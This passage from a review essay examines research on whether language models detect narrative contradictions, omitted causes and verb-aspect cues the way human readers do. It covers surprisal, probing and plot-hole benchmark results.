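Later experiments confirm that merely mentioning a word can raise the probability a model gives it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher probability to words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, even when the researchers had picked those words at random. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested ten models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" is wrong because she hasn't eaten an apple before. All ten models, including the fairly recent Qwen3-8B, nevertheless had lower surprisal at "apple"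 than in a version where she does not eat a green pear.

People are subject to the same illusion, as eye-tracking studies described by Takmaz and colleagues found that a matching word speeds up reading even when the story has negated it. A mention effect alone therefore does not show that a model reads differently from a person. The difference in the cake experiment would be one of degree, since any such effect in people was too weak to cancel the slowdown after a denial.

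Anne's story also differs from Megan's in using two words related in meaning, "decorations" and "sprinkles", instead of repeating one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly such a relation can affect the probabilities that models assign. It compares possible but odd events, such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, with impossible events involving a related word, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket. All the models tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, gave the impossible event the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better. The impossible events all involve lifeless things doing what only a person or animal can do, so the result may not carry over to missing objects.

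Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that in 26 models a sentence became more likely after appearing in the prompt, even if it was false. The effect was smaller in larger models, which offers more hope that the problem shrinks with size. But they studied repeated sentences, and the cake story depends on related words, for which Michaelov and colleagues found no such improvement.

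### Do the models lack script knowledge?

If the models miss the contradiction because the decorations were mentioned, they may still know the script for baking a cake well. Hong and colleagues reach a different conclusion, partly because of a check that a reviewer prompted. They asked two models directly whether decorations, or star-shaped sprinkles, were available to Anne. They asked once just after she got out the decorations or found she had none, and again just before the story mentioned the sprinkles.

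A later version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. The researchers infer that larger models understand and remember the denial, so the problem must be that they fail to use script knowledge. This doesn't follow, because a model can answer a question about decorations correctly and still give related words a higher probability when it continues the story. The check also didn't test the GPT-3.5 models used in the surprisal experiment, because OpenAI had withdrawn them by then.

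GPT-3's davinci-002 did very badly on the denials, but it did register contradictions, with one of the clearest effects in the experiment. This conflicts with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that older models fail to register contradictions because they can't represent negation. Perhaps davinci-002 had the information but couldn't use it to answer a yes-or-no question, or perhaps it tended to answer "yes".

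Other work also supports the researchers' conclusion. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compares people and models on inferences about what is typical in everyday events, and finds that models often lack the necessary knowledge. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) discusses the effect of stating something the script already implies. If someone says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", a listener may infer that Mary usually only orders drinks. The paper cites a 2024 finding that language models fail to make such inferences. Omitted events and needlessly stated ones both test whether a reader knows what a script lets a writer leave unsaid, and people seem to use that knowledge more readily than models do.

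### Removing the text in between

Smaller models might have failed because they lost track of the decorations over 74 words. To test this, Hong and colleagues deleted all the sentences between the two events and measured surprisal again. The smaller models' surprisal still didn't reflect the contradiction. But the effect also disappeared in the GPT-3.5 and Vicuna models, and text-davinci-003's estimated rise in surprisal fell from 80% to 22%.

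The deletion removed steps that the stories need. In the shortened version, Anne gets out the decorations and then adds the sprinkles, although she hasn't baked a cake. In another story, a traveller checks in her luggage and immediately collects it at the baggage claim, without taking a flight. The dependent event is strange in every version, which may hide the effect of the denial. The test therefore can't separate forgetting from a failure to connect the events. A better test would shorten the middle of the story but keep the necessary steps, for example by replacing the baking with "An hour later, the cake was ready."

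### The larger TRIP dataset

Because 21 stories is a small sample, Hong and colleagues repeated the test for contradictions on TRIP. Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021) built this dataset in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* from 675 plausible stories about household activities. Online workers wrote the stories, and other workers made 1,472 implausible versions by replacing one sentence at a time. Each new sentence had to make sense on its own but conflict with the rest of the story. In one plausible story, Ann unplugs the telephone and later writes in a book. In the implausible version, she hears the telephone ring instead.

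On TRIP, surprisal was reliably higher for the implausible versions in 13 of the 20 models, including all eight that had passed before. Text-davinci-003 again had one of the largest effects. The first result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of a few stories, though this comparison is less controlled. In the telephone example, the two versions end with different sentences, so one may have higher surprisal just because its words are less common. Other TRIP stories end with the same sentence in both versions. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) includes one in which Sarah either puts some pages inside her notebook or can't find the notebook, and then puts it next to the keyboard. Hong and colleagues don't separate these two types of story. TRIP also has no versions with an omitted cause and no reading times, so it can't be used to confirm the main difference between models and people.

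Storks and colleagues designed TRIP to test the reasons behind a model's choice. A model has to pick the plausible story, identify the two sentences that conflict in the other one, and name the physical states responsible, such as whether the telephone has power. On the test stories, their version of the RoBERTa model picked the right story 73% of the time, but got all three parts right only 9% of the time. When the researchers trained RoBERTa only to pick the plausible story, it was right 97% of the time. These are small models from before 2021, but given the gap between choosing a story and explaining the choice, higher surprisal for the ringing telephone may reflect only an association.

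### Can surprisal stand in for reading difficulty?

The comparison between Anne's readers and the models assumes that surprisal and reading time measure something similar. There is good evidence for surprisal theory, which holds that people take longer to process a word the less they expect it. Takmaz and colleagues found that surprisal from two Dutch models predicted how long people's eyes rested on the critical words of stories like Megan's. Lopes Rego, Snell and Meeter (2024), in *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading*, fed word probabilities into a simulation of eye movements. The simulation matched real readers more closely with probabilities from Meta's LLaMA than with those from the smaller GPT-2 or from people's own guesses at the next word.

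Most of the evidence on model size supports the opposite conclusion. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used the same 55 passages as Lopes Rego and colleagues. They found that reading times correlated best with two simple statistics, how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Models fitted reading times best early in training, when their predictions were closest to these statistics. Michaelov and Levy note that people usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word at first pass, which leaves little time to combine it with everything before it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds that large models predict rare words better than people can, so they underestimate how long people take to read them.

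Simple word statistics can't explain the cake result, however, because "sprinkles" follows "star-shaped" in every version. Those statistics predict no difference, yet people slowed by 23% after the denial. Michaelov and Levy themselves accept that more distant context affects reading. Hong and colleagues also timed whole sentences, which gave people longer to notice a clash.

A more serious problem for the cake experiment is that earlier text may affect models much more strongly than people. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) compared surprisal with how long people took to read a passage a second time. When the model's context also contained the first reading, its surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted people's reading times. The three versions of Anne's story differ in their earlier text, so the models' large response to a stated cause may partly reflect this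 sensitivity. The measurements also cover different text, since the reading times include "and cleaned up the kitchen" and the surprisal figures don't.

Surprisal can correctly predict the direction of an effect while getting its size wrong. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) describes earlier work in which surprisal correctly predicted that people slow down at sentences that first mislead them, but underestimated the slowdown. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses a stricter test than comparing patterns. It estimates from ordinary sentences how much reading time corresponds to each unit of surprisal, then uses that rate to predict the slowdown at difficult ones.

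Hong and colleagues could have done the same with the ordinary passages of their stories. They could then have converted GPT-3's rise of 7.63 for the omitted decorations into a predicted delay and compared it with people's average delay of 4%. No one seems to have published a rerun of these stories on models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun should add a version that mentions decorations but leaves open whether Anne has any, such as one in which she admires the decorations on a neighbour's cake.

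## How verb form changes which earlier event is taken as the cause

Hong and colleagues changed a whole event in each of their stories. A writer can also shift the likely cause by changing only the form of a verb. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models respond to such a change as people do. In one of their stories, Rob and Alisha share the housework. The key sentence is either "Rob was washing the dishes" or "Rob washed the dishes". Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, the story ends with "Suddenly there was a loud noise."

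In some stories, either of two earlier events could have caused the outcome, such as a noise that could have come from Rob or Alisha. Both people and models named the first event as the cause more often when it was described as still going on ("was washing"), but most models did so less often than people. The models were also much more likely than people to conclude that an unfinished action had been completed.

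### Why "was washing" keeps an event open

Both sentences about Rob are in the past tense, but they differ in grammatical aspect, which is how a verb presents the course of an event. The past progressive ("was washing") is imperfective, which means it shows the event under way and leaves out its end. The simple past ("washed") is perfective here and presents the event as complete.

The difference matters most for actions with a natural end point, which linguists call accomplishments. If the phone interrupts Rob while he is washing the dishes, he hasn't yet washed the dishes. But someone who is interrupted while walking in the park has still walked in the park.

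The operativity test requires a cause to still be in force when the effect occurs, and verb form can indicate whether it is. *It is Time to Tackle Aspect!* (Schramm, 2017) gives a story in which Shelley "was passing" or "passed" a slow pickup truck on a country road. A deer charges out of the woods, she yanks the steering wheel, and a few sentences later she feels a strong bump. She may have hit the pickup if she was still passing it, but she probably hit the deer if she had already passed the pickup.

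Completing an action doesn't always rule it out so firmly as a cause. A stack of clean plates can still fall over after Rob has finished. In another of the stories, from *Aspect Comprehension And Processing In Narratives By Native Spanish Speakers* (Riddle, 2017), Carl is waiting to hear whether Miriam will move in with him. Depending on the version, Miriam "finally was sending" or "sent" her positive answer. She then learns that their investments are doing badly, which Carl already knows. At the end, Carl feels extremely depressed. If Miriam is still sending the message, he may be depressed because he hasn't heard from her. Once she has sent it, the investments are the better explanation.

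### How people read the stories

In *Processing of Aspectual Meanings by Non-Native and Native English Speakers* (2016), Schramm and Mensink gave 16 stories of this kind to native speakers and to advanced learners of English from Saudi Arabia. Schramm reported 48 native speakers and 25 learners in a conference abstract, *Subtleties of Grammar-Cued Aspect* (2014).

While reading, people completed partial words with the first word that came to mind. One partial word could be completed with a noun from the first possible cause (for example, "M E _ _ _ _ _" with "message"). People who still had that event active in memory should have produced the noun more often. The partial word appeared either right after the first possible cause or after the final effect. At the end of each story, people also wrote down what they thought had caused the effect.

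Riddle gives the native speakers' rates of completing the word with the noun from the story:

| Position of the puzzle | Past progressive | Simple past |
|---|---|---|
| After the first possible cause | 69% | 56% |
| After the final effect | 61% | 42% |

The difference in the first row may have little to do with causes. Stories usually tell their main events in the simple past and use the progressive for background, so readers may remember "She finally was sending the message" because it sounds odd. The second row is better evidence because people had read several more sentences by then and the gap was at least as large. Schramm and Mensink conclude that verb form affects which events native readers have available when they infer a cause.

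The learners seemed not to notice the verb form, and their rates after the final effect were 46% and 42%. Riddle repeated the experiment with 18 speakers of Spanish, which marks the progressive much as English does. They completed more of the words after the progressive but left most of the questions about causes blank, so the result provides little evidence about their causal inferences.

### Is Lena downstairs?

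De Langis and colleagues gave both versions of the 16 stories to GPT-4o and six open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). All seven came out in 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026. None is a reasoning model, and the prompts asked for answers without explanations. The researchers combined three versions of the instructions with ten layouts to make 30 wordings of each prompt. This guards against results that depend on one phrasing, but 16 stories is still a small sample.

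The first test checked if the models understood that the progressive leaves open whether an action was completed. For example, they read that Lena "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, then judged the phrase "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" as "True", "False", "Both" or "Can't Decide". The table shows how often models and people gave the expected answer across the stories.

| Verb form | Phrase | Expected answer | Models | People |
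|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple past | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Simple past | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Past progressive | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Past progressive | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models did about as well as people on finished actions and far worse on unfinished ones. Verb form still affected their answers. They accepted phrases like "Lena downstairs" 88% of the time after the simple past and at most 65% of the time after the progressive. But anyone who rejects "Lena downstairs" should accept "Lena not downstairs", and the models accepted the second phrase only about half as often as they rejected the first. Difficulty with the word "not" may explain part of their poor performance on unfinished actions.

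The expected answers are debatable. "Lena was running down the stairs" means that she was on the stairs at that moment, but she may not have reached the bottom, and "Lena not downstairs" doesn't specify a time. "Can't Decide" is a reasonable answer, but it counted as wrong. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) treat "unknown" as the correct answer when a sentence mentions only that someone was building something. People also departed from the expected answers about unfinished actions, in 39% of cases for one phrase and 29% for the other. Comparing the models with people is therefore more informative than comparing them with a perfect score.

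The extra answer options can't explain that gap. The models chose "Both" or "Can't Decide" in 9% of their answers. If the table's four rows represent equal numbers of answers and all of these choices fell in the last row, counting them all as correct would raise the models' score there from 18% to 54%, still well short of 71%.

De Langis and colleagues don't describe the people they compared the models with. The instructions for this test come from *Implicit Textually Enhanced Processing of Aspectual Meanings in English Learners* (Schramm, Haser and colleagues, 2022), whose main participants were 91 native German speakers learning English. The human rates come from a later dataset on the learning of aspect. If the people in that dataset were also learning English, the gap between the models and native English speakers may be even wider.

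### What caused the noise?

The models also did the word puzzles. De Langis and colleagues report that the models' completions roughly followed the human pattern right after the first possible cause. After the final effect, the models produced the noun about a third less often, and the difference between the verb forms shrank. The averages in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with this account, because they are higher for the simple past (49%) than for the progressive (41%), the reverse of the human result.

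The puzzle is an odd measure for a language model, because the model has the story in its context and doesn't need to remember it. The published prompt also presents both halves of the story together, so unless the researchers sent them separately, the models had already read about the noise when they solved the puzzle about the dishes.

The open question, such as "Why was there a loud noise?", tests causal inference more directly. On average, the models named the first event in 35% of their answers when it was in the progressive and 17% when it was in the simple past. Verb form changed people's answers in the same direction. Most models named the progressive event less often than people did, though the larger ones came closer, and Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did well. The models named the first event more often when the word puzzle came just before the question, perhaps because its solution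 was a hint. People had the same puzzles, so the hint doesn't obviously favour either group.

When the first event was in the simple past, about a third of people still named it as the cause, while all seven models named it much less often. De Langis and colleagues think people interpret stories more flexibly than models do in their search for coherence. But the theory predicts that a completed event is less likely to be taken as the cause, so on this point the models were closer to the prediction than people were.

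The scoring may also have lowered the models' rate. The researchers used an OpenAI model to sort the answers and told it to reject any that treated the first event as completed. This rule would exclude a sensible explanation like "the clean dishes fell over" from the answers that name Rob's dishes. One of the researchers scored 128 answers by hand and agreed closely with the automatic scores, but Schramm and Mensink may not have scored people's answers by the same rule. If they were more lenient, the models' 17% isn't comparable with the one-third rate for people.

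### Typical verb use or distant events?

De Langis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' results. Stories usually describe accomplishments in the simple past, so models may treat them as finished regardless of the verb form. Or models may make poor use of events from much earlier in the story.

The answers about Lena support the first explanation. The prompt for that test repeated the key sentence just above the phrase, so distance is very unlikely to have mattered. The models' scores on unfinished actions also stayed low when the researchers removed the story and showed only the sentence.

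Typical verb use can't fully explain the answers about causes, though. A model that treated "was washing" and "washed" alike would name Rob equally often in both versions, but the models named the first event twice as often when it was in the progressive. Distance fits the answers better, because most models named the first event less often than people did in both versions. However, the second possible cause, which is always nearer to the effect, may also be more plausible, as when someone having a terrible day is holding a vase. Moving Rob's sentence to just before the noise would show how much distance matters.

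Ma and Miyao's experiment used single sentences, so it involved no distant events. They asked seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether "The carpenter was building a gazebo" means that he built one. Six of the models answered yes for such sentences at least 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5 did 53% of the time. Even when the sentence added that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on, the models answered yes between 46% and 75% of the time.

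Ma and Miyao attribute this to a strong expectation that people achieve their goals. This expectation is about how events usually turn out, so it differs from reliance on how writers typically use verbs. In the interrupted sentences, the models were right 46% of the time about movement towards a goal, such as crossing something, but only 18% of the time about making something. Verb form alone wouldn't explain the difference, because both kinds of sentence use the progressive, though there were only eight verbs of movement. Many of the wrong answers could also come from a simpler shortcut, in which a model accepts "The carpenter built a gazebo" because it repeats most of the words in the original sentence.

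Larger models did much better in Ma and Miyao's test. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, always inferred completion from the plain progressive, while the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered "unknown" 91% of the time. De Langis and colleagues found no clear benefit of size in their true-or-false test. Different instructions may explain the different results. Ma and Miyao told the models to act as strict logicians and avoid common-sense assumptions, whereas de Langis and colleagues asked for the first understanding that came to mind. Larger models may just be better at following the stricter instruction.

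Asking for a chain of thought raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's accuracy on sentences like the one about the gazebo from 2% to 67%. But it lowered accuracy from 98% to 65% on sentences such as "The athletes were running on the track", which does imply that they ran. Writing out its reasoning made the model more likely to reject the inference from a progressive verb to the simple past, even when the inference was valid.

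## Noticing events that contradict the story

A character's traits and surroundings explain much of what happens in a story. A reader who knows that Mary is a strict vegetarian understands why she orders a salad. If she orders a cheeseburger instead, the reader has to notice the conflict before looking for another explanation. Two groups of researchers have tested whether language models detect such conflicts. In one experiment, the models' word probabilities and activations reflected most of the contradictions, yet most of the models rated the contradictory stories almost as coherent as the consistent ones. In the other, the best models of early 2025 found plot holes in short stories about as well as English students did, but were little better than chance on longer ones.

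### Mary orders a cheeseburger

Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien used the cheeseburger story in a 1993 reading experiment. In one version, Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In the other, she never worries about her diet. Some sentences later, both versions include the same sentence, in which Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. People read such a sentence more slowly when it contradicts the earlier text. *Learning from texts* treats the slowdown as evidence that earlier information becomes active again as people read on. *Children’s comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes the method as a test of comprehension monitoring, which involves noticing when new information conflicts with earlier information and repairing one's understanding when necessary.

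The target sentence stays the same and only the earlier text changes, as in the cake experiment, where people slowed down after a denied cause. Mary's order also makes sense next to the neighbouring sentences, because people in restaurants often order cheeseburgers. Only readers who can still recall Mary's diet have a reason to slow down. This is hard to reconcile with the minimalist hypothesis, although a minimalist could reply that a burger quickly brings a vegetarian to mind.

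Later experiments varied the conflict between a sentence and the story. In *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information*, Rizzella and O'Brien (2024) gave people sentences that fitted a character's present but clashed with events in the character's future. Readers had trouble immediately if the information about the future was readily available or the story strongly supported it. In 1998, O'Brien and three colleagues tested stories with an added passage that explained away the conflict, and found that this reduced readers' difficulty but didn't eliminate it.

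### Twenty-five pairs of stories

Some of the researchers behind the verb-form experiment have since applied this method to language models. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 pairs of stories from Rizzella and O'Brien and seven more that the team wrote with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. The team tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion), all trained to follow instructions. They also tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

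The first measure was perplexity, which is surprisal averaged over the words of a passage and then exponentiated. For a target sentence $t$ of $n$ words after a story $s$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t \mid s) = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(w_i)}$$

An average surprisal of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. All six models had higher average perplexity for the target sentence when it contradicted the story.

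Next, de Langis and colleagues trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether it had been given the contradictory or the consistent version. One set of probes used activations from the end of the target sentence, and another used those from the end of the story. Finally, the researchers asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 wordings of the prompt.

The table gives the accuracy of perplexity and the probes in separating the two versions, followed by the models' average coherence ratings.

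| Model | Perplexity | Probe at target | Probe at story's end | Rating, consistent | Rating, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 77% | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

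Only Llama 70B and Qwen3-8B rated the contradictory stories more than a point lower for coherence than the consistent versions, and even these two gave them average ratings above 4, the neutral point of the scale. Asking the models to judge coherence with a true-or-false question didn't help. Every model's ratings of story quality differed by less than half a point between the two versions.

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models did not do substantially better, but their evidence is mixed. The reasoning version of Llama 8B distinguished contradictory stories from consistent ones no better than the ordinary version. However, Qwen3-8B rated contradictory stories 1.17 points lower, while Qwen2.5 7B rated the two kinds almost the same. Reasoning could explain this difference, but so could Qwen3 being a newer generation of model. Qwen3-8B's chains of thought also contained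 false alarms. One described as odd that a man called Bill did extra workouts before and after his walks.

### Why the probes did better than the models' answers

De Langis and colleagues describe a gap between the signals that probes detect inside the models and the models' stated judgements. The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and applied them to the one sentence that mattered. A model rating a whole story has to find that sentence itself, with no examples of what counts as incoherent.

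The gap between the probes and the models' answers about coherence also depends on where the researchers place the probe. Averaged over the six models, the probes were right 87% of the time at the target sentence and 70% at the end of the story, while the answers were right 67% of the time. The models answer after the story has ended, and by then the probes' accuracy had already fallen by 17 of the 20 points that separate 87% from 67%. For Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B, the answers were more accurate than the probe at the end of the story.

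One explanation is that the models lose track of the contradiction as they read on. But De Langis and colleagues point out that a language model can use its activations for earlier words, so it may not need to carry the information forward to the last word, where the second probe tests for it. In that case the information would still be available when the model rates the story, which would leave unexplained why the rating doesn't reflect it.

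A third possibility is that the ratings are partly reasonable. A story with one sentence out of place is still mostly coherent, so a score of 5 out of 7 is defensible. The study has no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings, only reading times. Researchers could collect such ratings, as in *Validation of illustrated texts*, where people rated how consistent each sentence was with everything they had read so far. That question would suit language models better than one about the whole story because it focuses on single sentences, as the probes do. However, the near-identical ratings from Qwen2.5 7B would be hard to defend on any scale.

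### Contradictory or just unexpected?

The probes may have responded to surprise instead of contradiction. To check this, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories, which explains away the contradiction. In this version, Joan overhears people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. The story still describes a vegetarian who loves health food, but Mary's cheeseburger no longer contradicts it.

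The probes barely distinguished these explained stories from the contradictory ones. Their accuracy was 41% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. They had reached 80% to 92% when distinguishing consistent stories from contradictory ones. De Langis and colleagues infer that the models have no robust representation of coherence and may rely on learned expectations about stories.

Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. If the probes detected surprise, they should have easily distinguished explained stories from consistent ones, provided the cheeseburger is a surprise in the explained version too. Their accuracy was only 43% to 54%. Perhaps the explained stories fall between the other two kinds, too close to each for a probe to distinguish them reliably. The probes may also have had too few stories to learn subtle distinctions. People don't separate surprise from contradiction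 perfectly either, since an explanation doesn't fully remove their difficulty with the target sentence.

### Deserts and vegetarians

Three people sorted the 25 contradictory stories by type. In ten, an event conflicts with its setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. In the other 15, a character's behaviour conflicts with an established trait, as with Mary's order or a woman who loves dogs but runs away from one in fear.

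Perplexity rose more for conflicts with the setting than for conflicts with a character's traits, and the probes generally detected setting conflicts more accurately. De Langis and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps with the setting, because deserts are dry in most texts, whereas a character's traits exist only in the story. But the fact that vegetarians don't eat cheeseburgers is also stored knowledge. It might be more precise to say that Mary's story also requires the model to keep track of who the vegetarian is, whereas a rainstorm conflicts with a desert setting whoever is on holiday there.

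De Langis and colleagues also say that human readers show no such difference, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They compared how long people took to read the target sentences in the two groups of stories. The averages were similar, at 1,968 milliseconds for settings and 1,914 for traits, but each combines the consistent and contradictory versions, so they don't show whether a contradiction slowed people more in one group than in the other. The researchers didn't test that because they had too little data.

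### Does a model use the information that a probe finds?

Researchers have to alter a model's activations to test whether it uses what a probe finds. In October 2026, Liu, Joshi and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* for a broader property, how much a text reads like a story. They measured it by how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another and how vivid the world is.

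The researchers studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into a large number of separate features, and picked the features that were more active in more story-like texts. Llama had 1,211 of these. They then set the picked features to zero and compared the effect with removing the same number of features at random.

Removing these features made the models worse at predicting the next word, and the effect was larger for more story-like text. It also changed what Gemma and Llama wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. Without the features linked to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and that the first step is to identify the problem.

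Liu and colleagues then gave Gemma and Llama multiple-choice tests. In one, the model picks the sensible ending for a four-sentence story. With all features intact, Gemma was right 82.7% of the time and Llama 85%. Removing the story features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. In another test, on unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts, the extra drop was 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama. Neither model had a comparable drop on elementary science questions.

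The two models therefore use some of this information when they complete stories, and perhaps a little of it when they infer causes. The results don't show whether models use the signal that de Langis and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues didn't look for features that mark contradictions. Some of the features they removed seem to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which are common in stories but have little to do with coherence.

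A direct test would be to remove from a model's activations the information that distinguishes the two versions of Mary's story, then ask for the ratings again. If the model uses that information, its rating for the contradictory version should rise. Llama 3.1 70B would be a good model to try because its ratings of the two versions differ enough for a change to be visible, while those of Llama 3.1 8B are almost equal.

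### Plot holes in old tales

Readers rarely rate a story's coherence on a scale, but they do complain about plot holes. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, asked models whether a tale contains a plot hole and, if so, where. They concentrated on continuity errors, which they define formally. Let $F$ be the set of statements that are true in a story $f$. A statement $\phi_e$ in $F$ is a continuity error if the others imply that it is false:

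$$\mathrm{isTrue}(f, F \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \mathrm{isTrue}(f, \neg \phi_e)$$

A fuller definition also includes what readers believe about the world. In the film *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters try to discover the meaning of his last word. Viewers know without being told that a man who dies alone has nobody to hear him.

Ahuja and colleagues took fairy tales, legends and other short stories from the free online library Project Gutenberg and used GPT-4 models to insert the errors:

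1. Divide the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes, and keep those of moderate importance to the plot.
3. Rewrite the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Show a model the changed lines, and keep the story only if it finds a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.

At least three people then checked each story, and about 70% of the stories passed. In one, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, but by the end they are plodding through the morning mist under blooming branches. In another, a recluse who never spoke of his affairs disappears, and the neighbours discuss the personal stories he had shared with them over the years.

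The finished test has 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 unedited originals, averaging about 730 words each. Many of the errors concern facts rather than causes, such as the time of day on the refugees' road. To find them, a reader has to keep a situation model up to date. Causal reasoning about a story requires this too, but a good score wouldn't show that a language model understands why events happen.

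### English students and language models

Nine undergraduates studying English provided the human baseline by judging 50 of the stories, with three answers per story. They got the same instructions as the models and a bonus for high accuracy.

In the table, "plot hole or not" is the share of correct yes-or-no answers. For "with location", a correct "yes" counts only if the answer also identifies a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. The longer tales are about 1,200 to 4,000 words long.

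| Reader or model | Short: plot hole or not | Short: with location | Long: plot hole or not | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 55% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
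| o3-mini, low effort | 55% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the students on the short tales, though the human score is uncertain by several percentage points because it is based on 50 stories. Most of the other models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B would have scored higher at locating plot holes if it had answered "no plot hole" every time.

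The students and the models made different kinds of mistakes, even where their total scores were similar. The students found 64% of the plot holes, and 84% of the stories they flagged did have one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 83%, but more than a quarter of the stories it flagged had no plot hole. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at medium effort, found only 42% but was almost always right when it reported one.

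Ahuja and colleagues examined why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors. The models sometimes mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted the characters still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. In one story, a character says he won't try any suit more than once and then tries on several suits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly called this a contradiction. The students rarely made reasoning errors like these and mostly just overlooked details.

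Some of the apparent false alarms were real plot holes. Ahuja and colleagues showed the plot holes that models reported in the original stories to human reviewers, who accepted 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 23% of o3-mini's. The researchers removed the stories with accepted plot holes before calculating the final scores.

### Longer tales and more reasoning

On the longer tales, the best score when models also had to locate the plot hole was o1's 53%, only two points above the score for always answering "no plot hole". Length is probably part of the reason. Within the short set, nearly every model also did worse on longer stories, but the correlations were weak, mostly between −0.1 and −0.2. The long set also differs from the short one in consisting only of fairy tales. Nobody tested human readers on the longer tales, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen.

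Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not improve the scores of o1 or o3-mini on the short tales. The score with location went from 65% to 64% for o1 and from 52% to 47% for o3-mini, even though o3-mini wrote more than five times as much. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 55% to 66%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher than that with about a tenth of the text.

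At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini flagged many more stories. It found 57% of the plot holes, up from 17%, so its yes-or-no accuracy rose, but it often pointed to the wrong sentences. On the longer tales at high effort, it also reported plot holes in most of the clean stories, and its score when location counted fell to 7%. These results suggest that a model that keeps searching for a contradiction may eventually report one that isn't there. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often chose a wrong candidate and based the rest of their reasoning on it.

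The number of possible contradictions grows with at least the square of a story's length. A 50-sentence story has 1,225 pairs of sentences, and a 200-sentence story has 19,900. A model can't write about each pair in turn, so it needs some way to pick out suspicious pairs before it starts reasoning in words.

### Training a model to find plot holes

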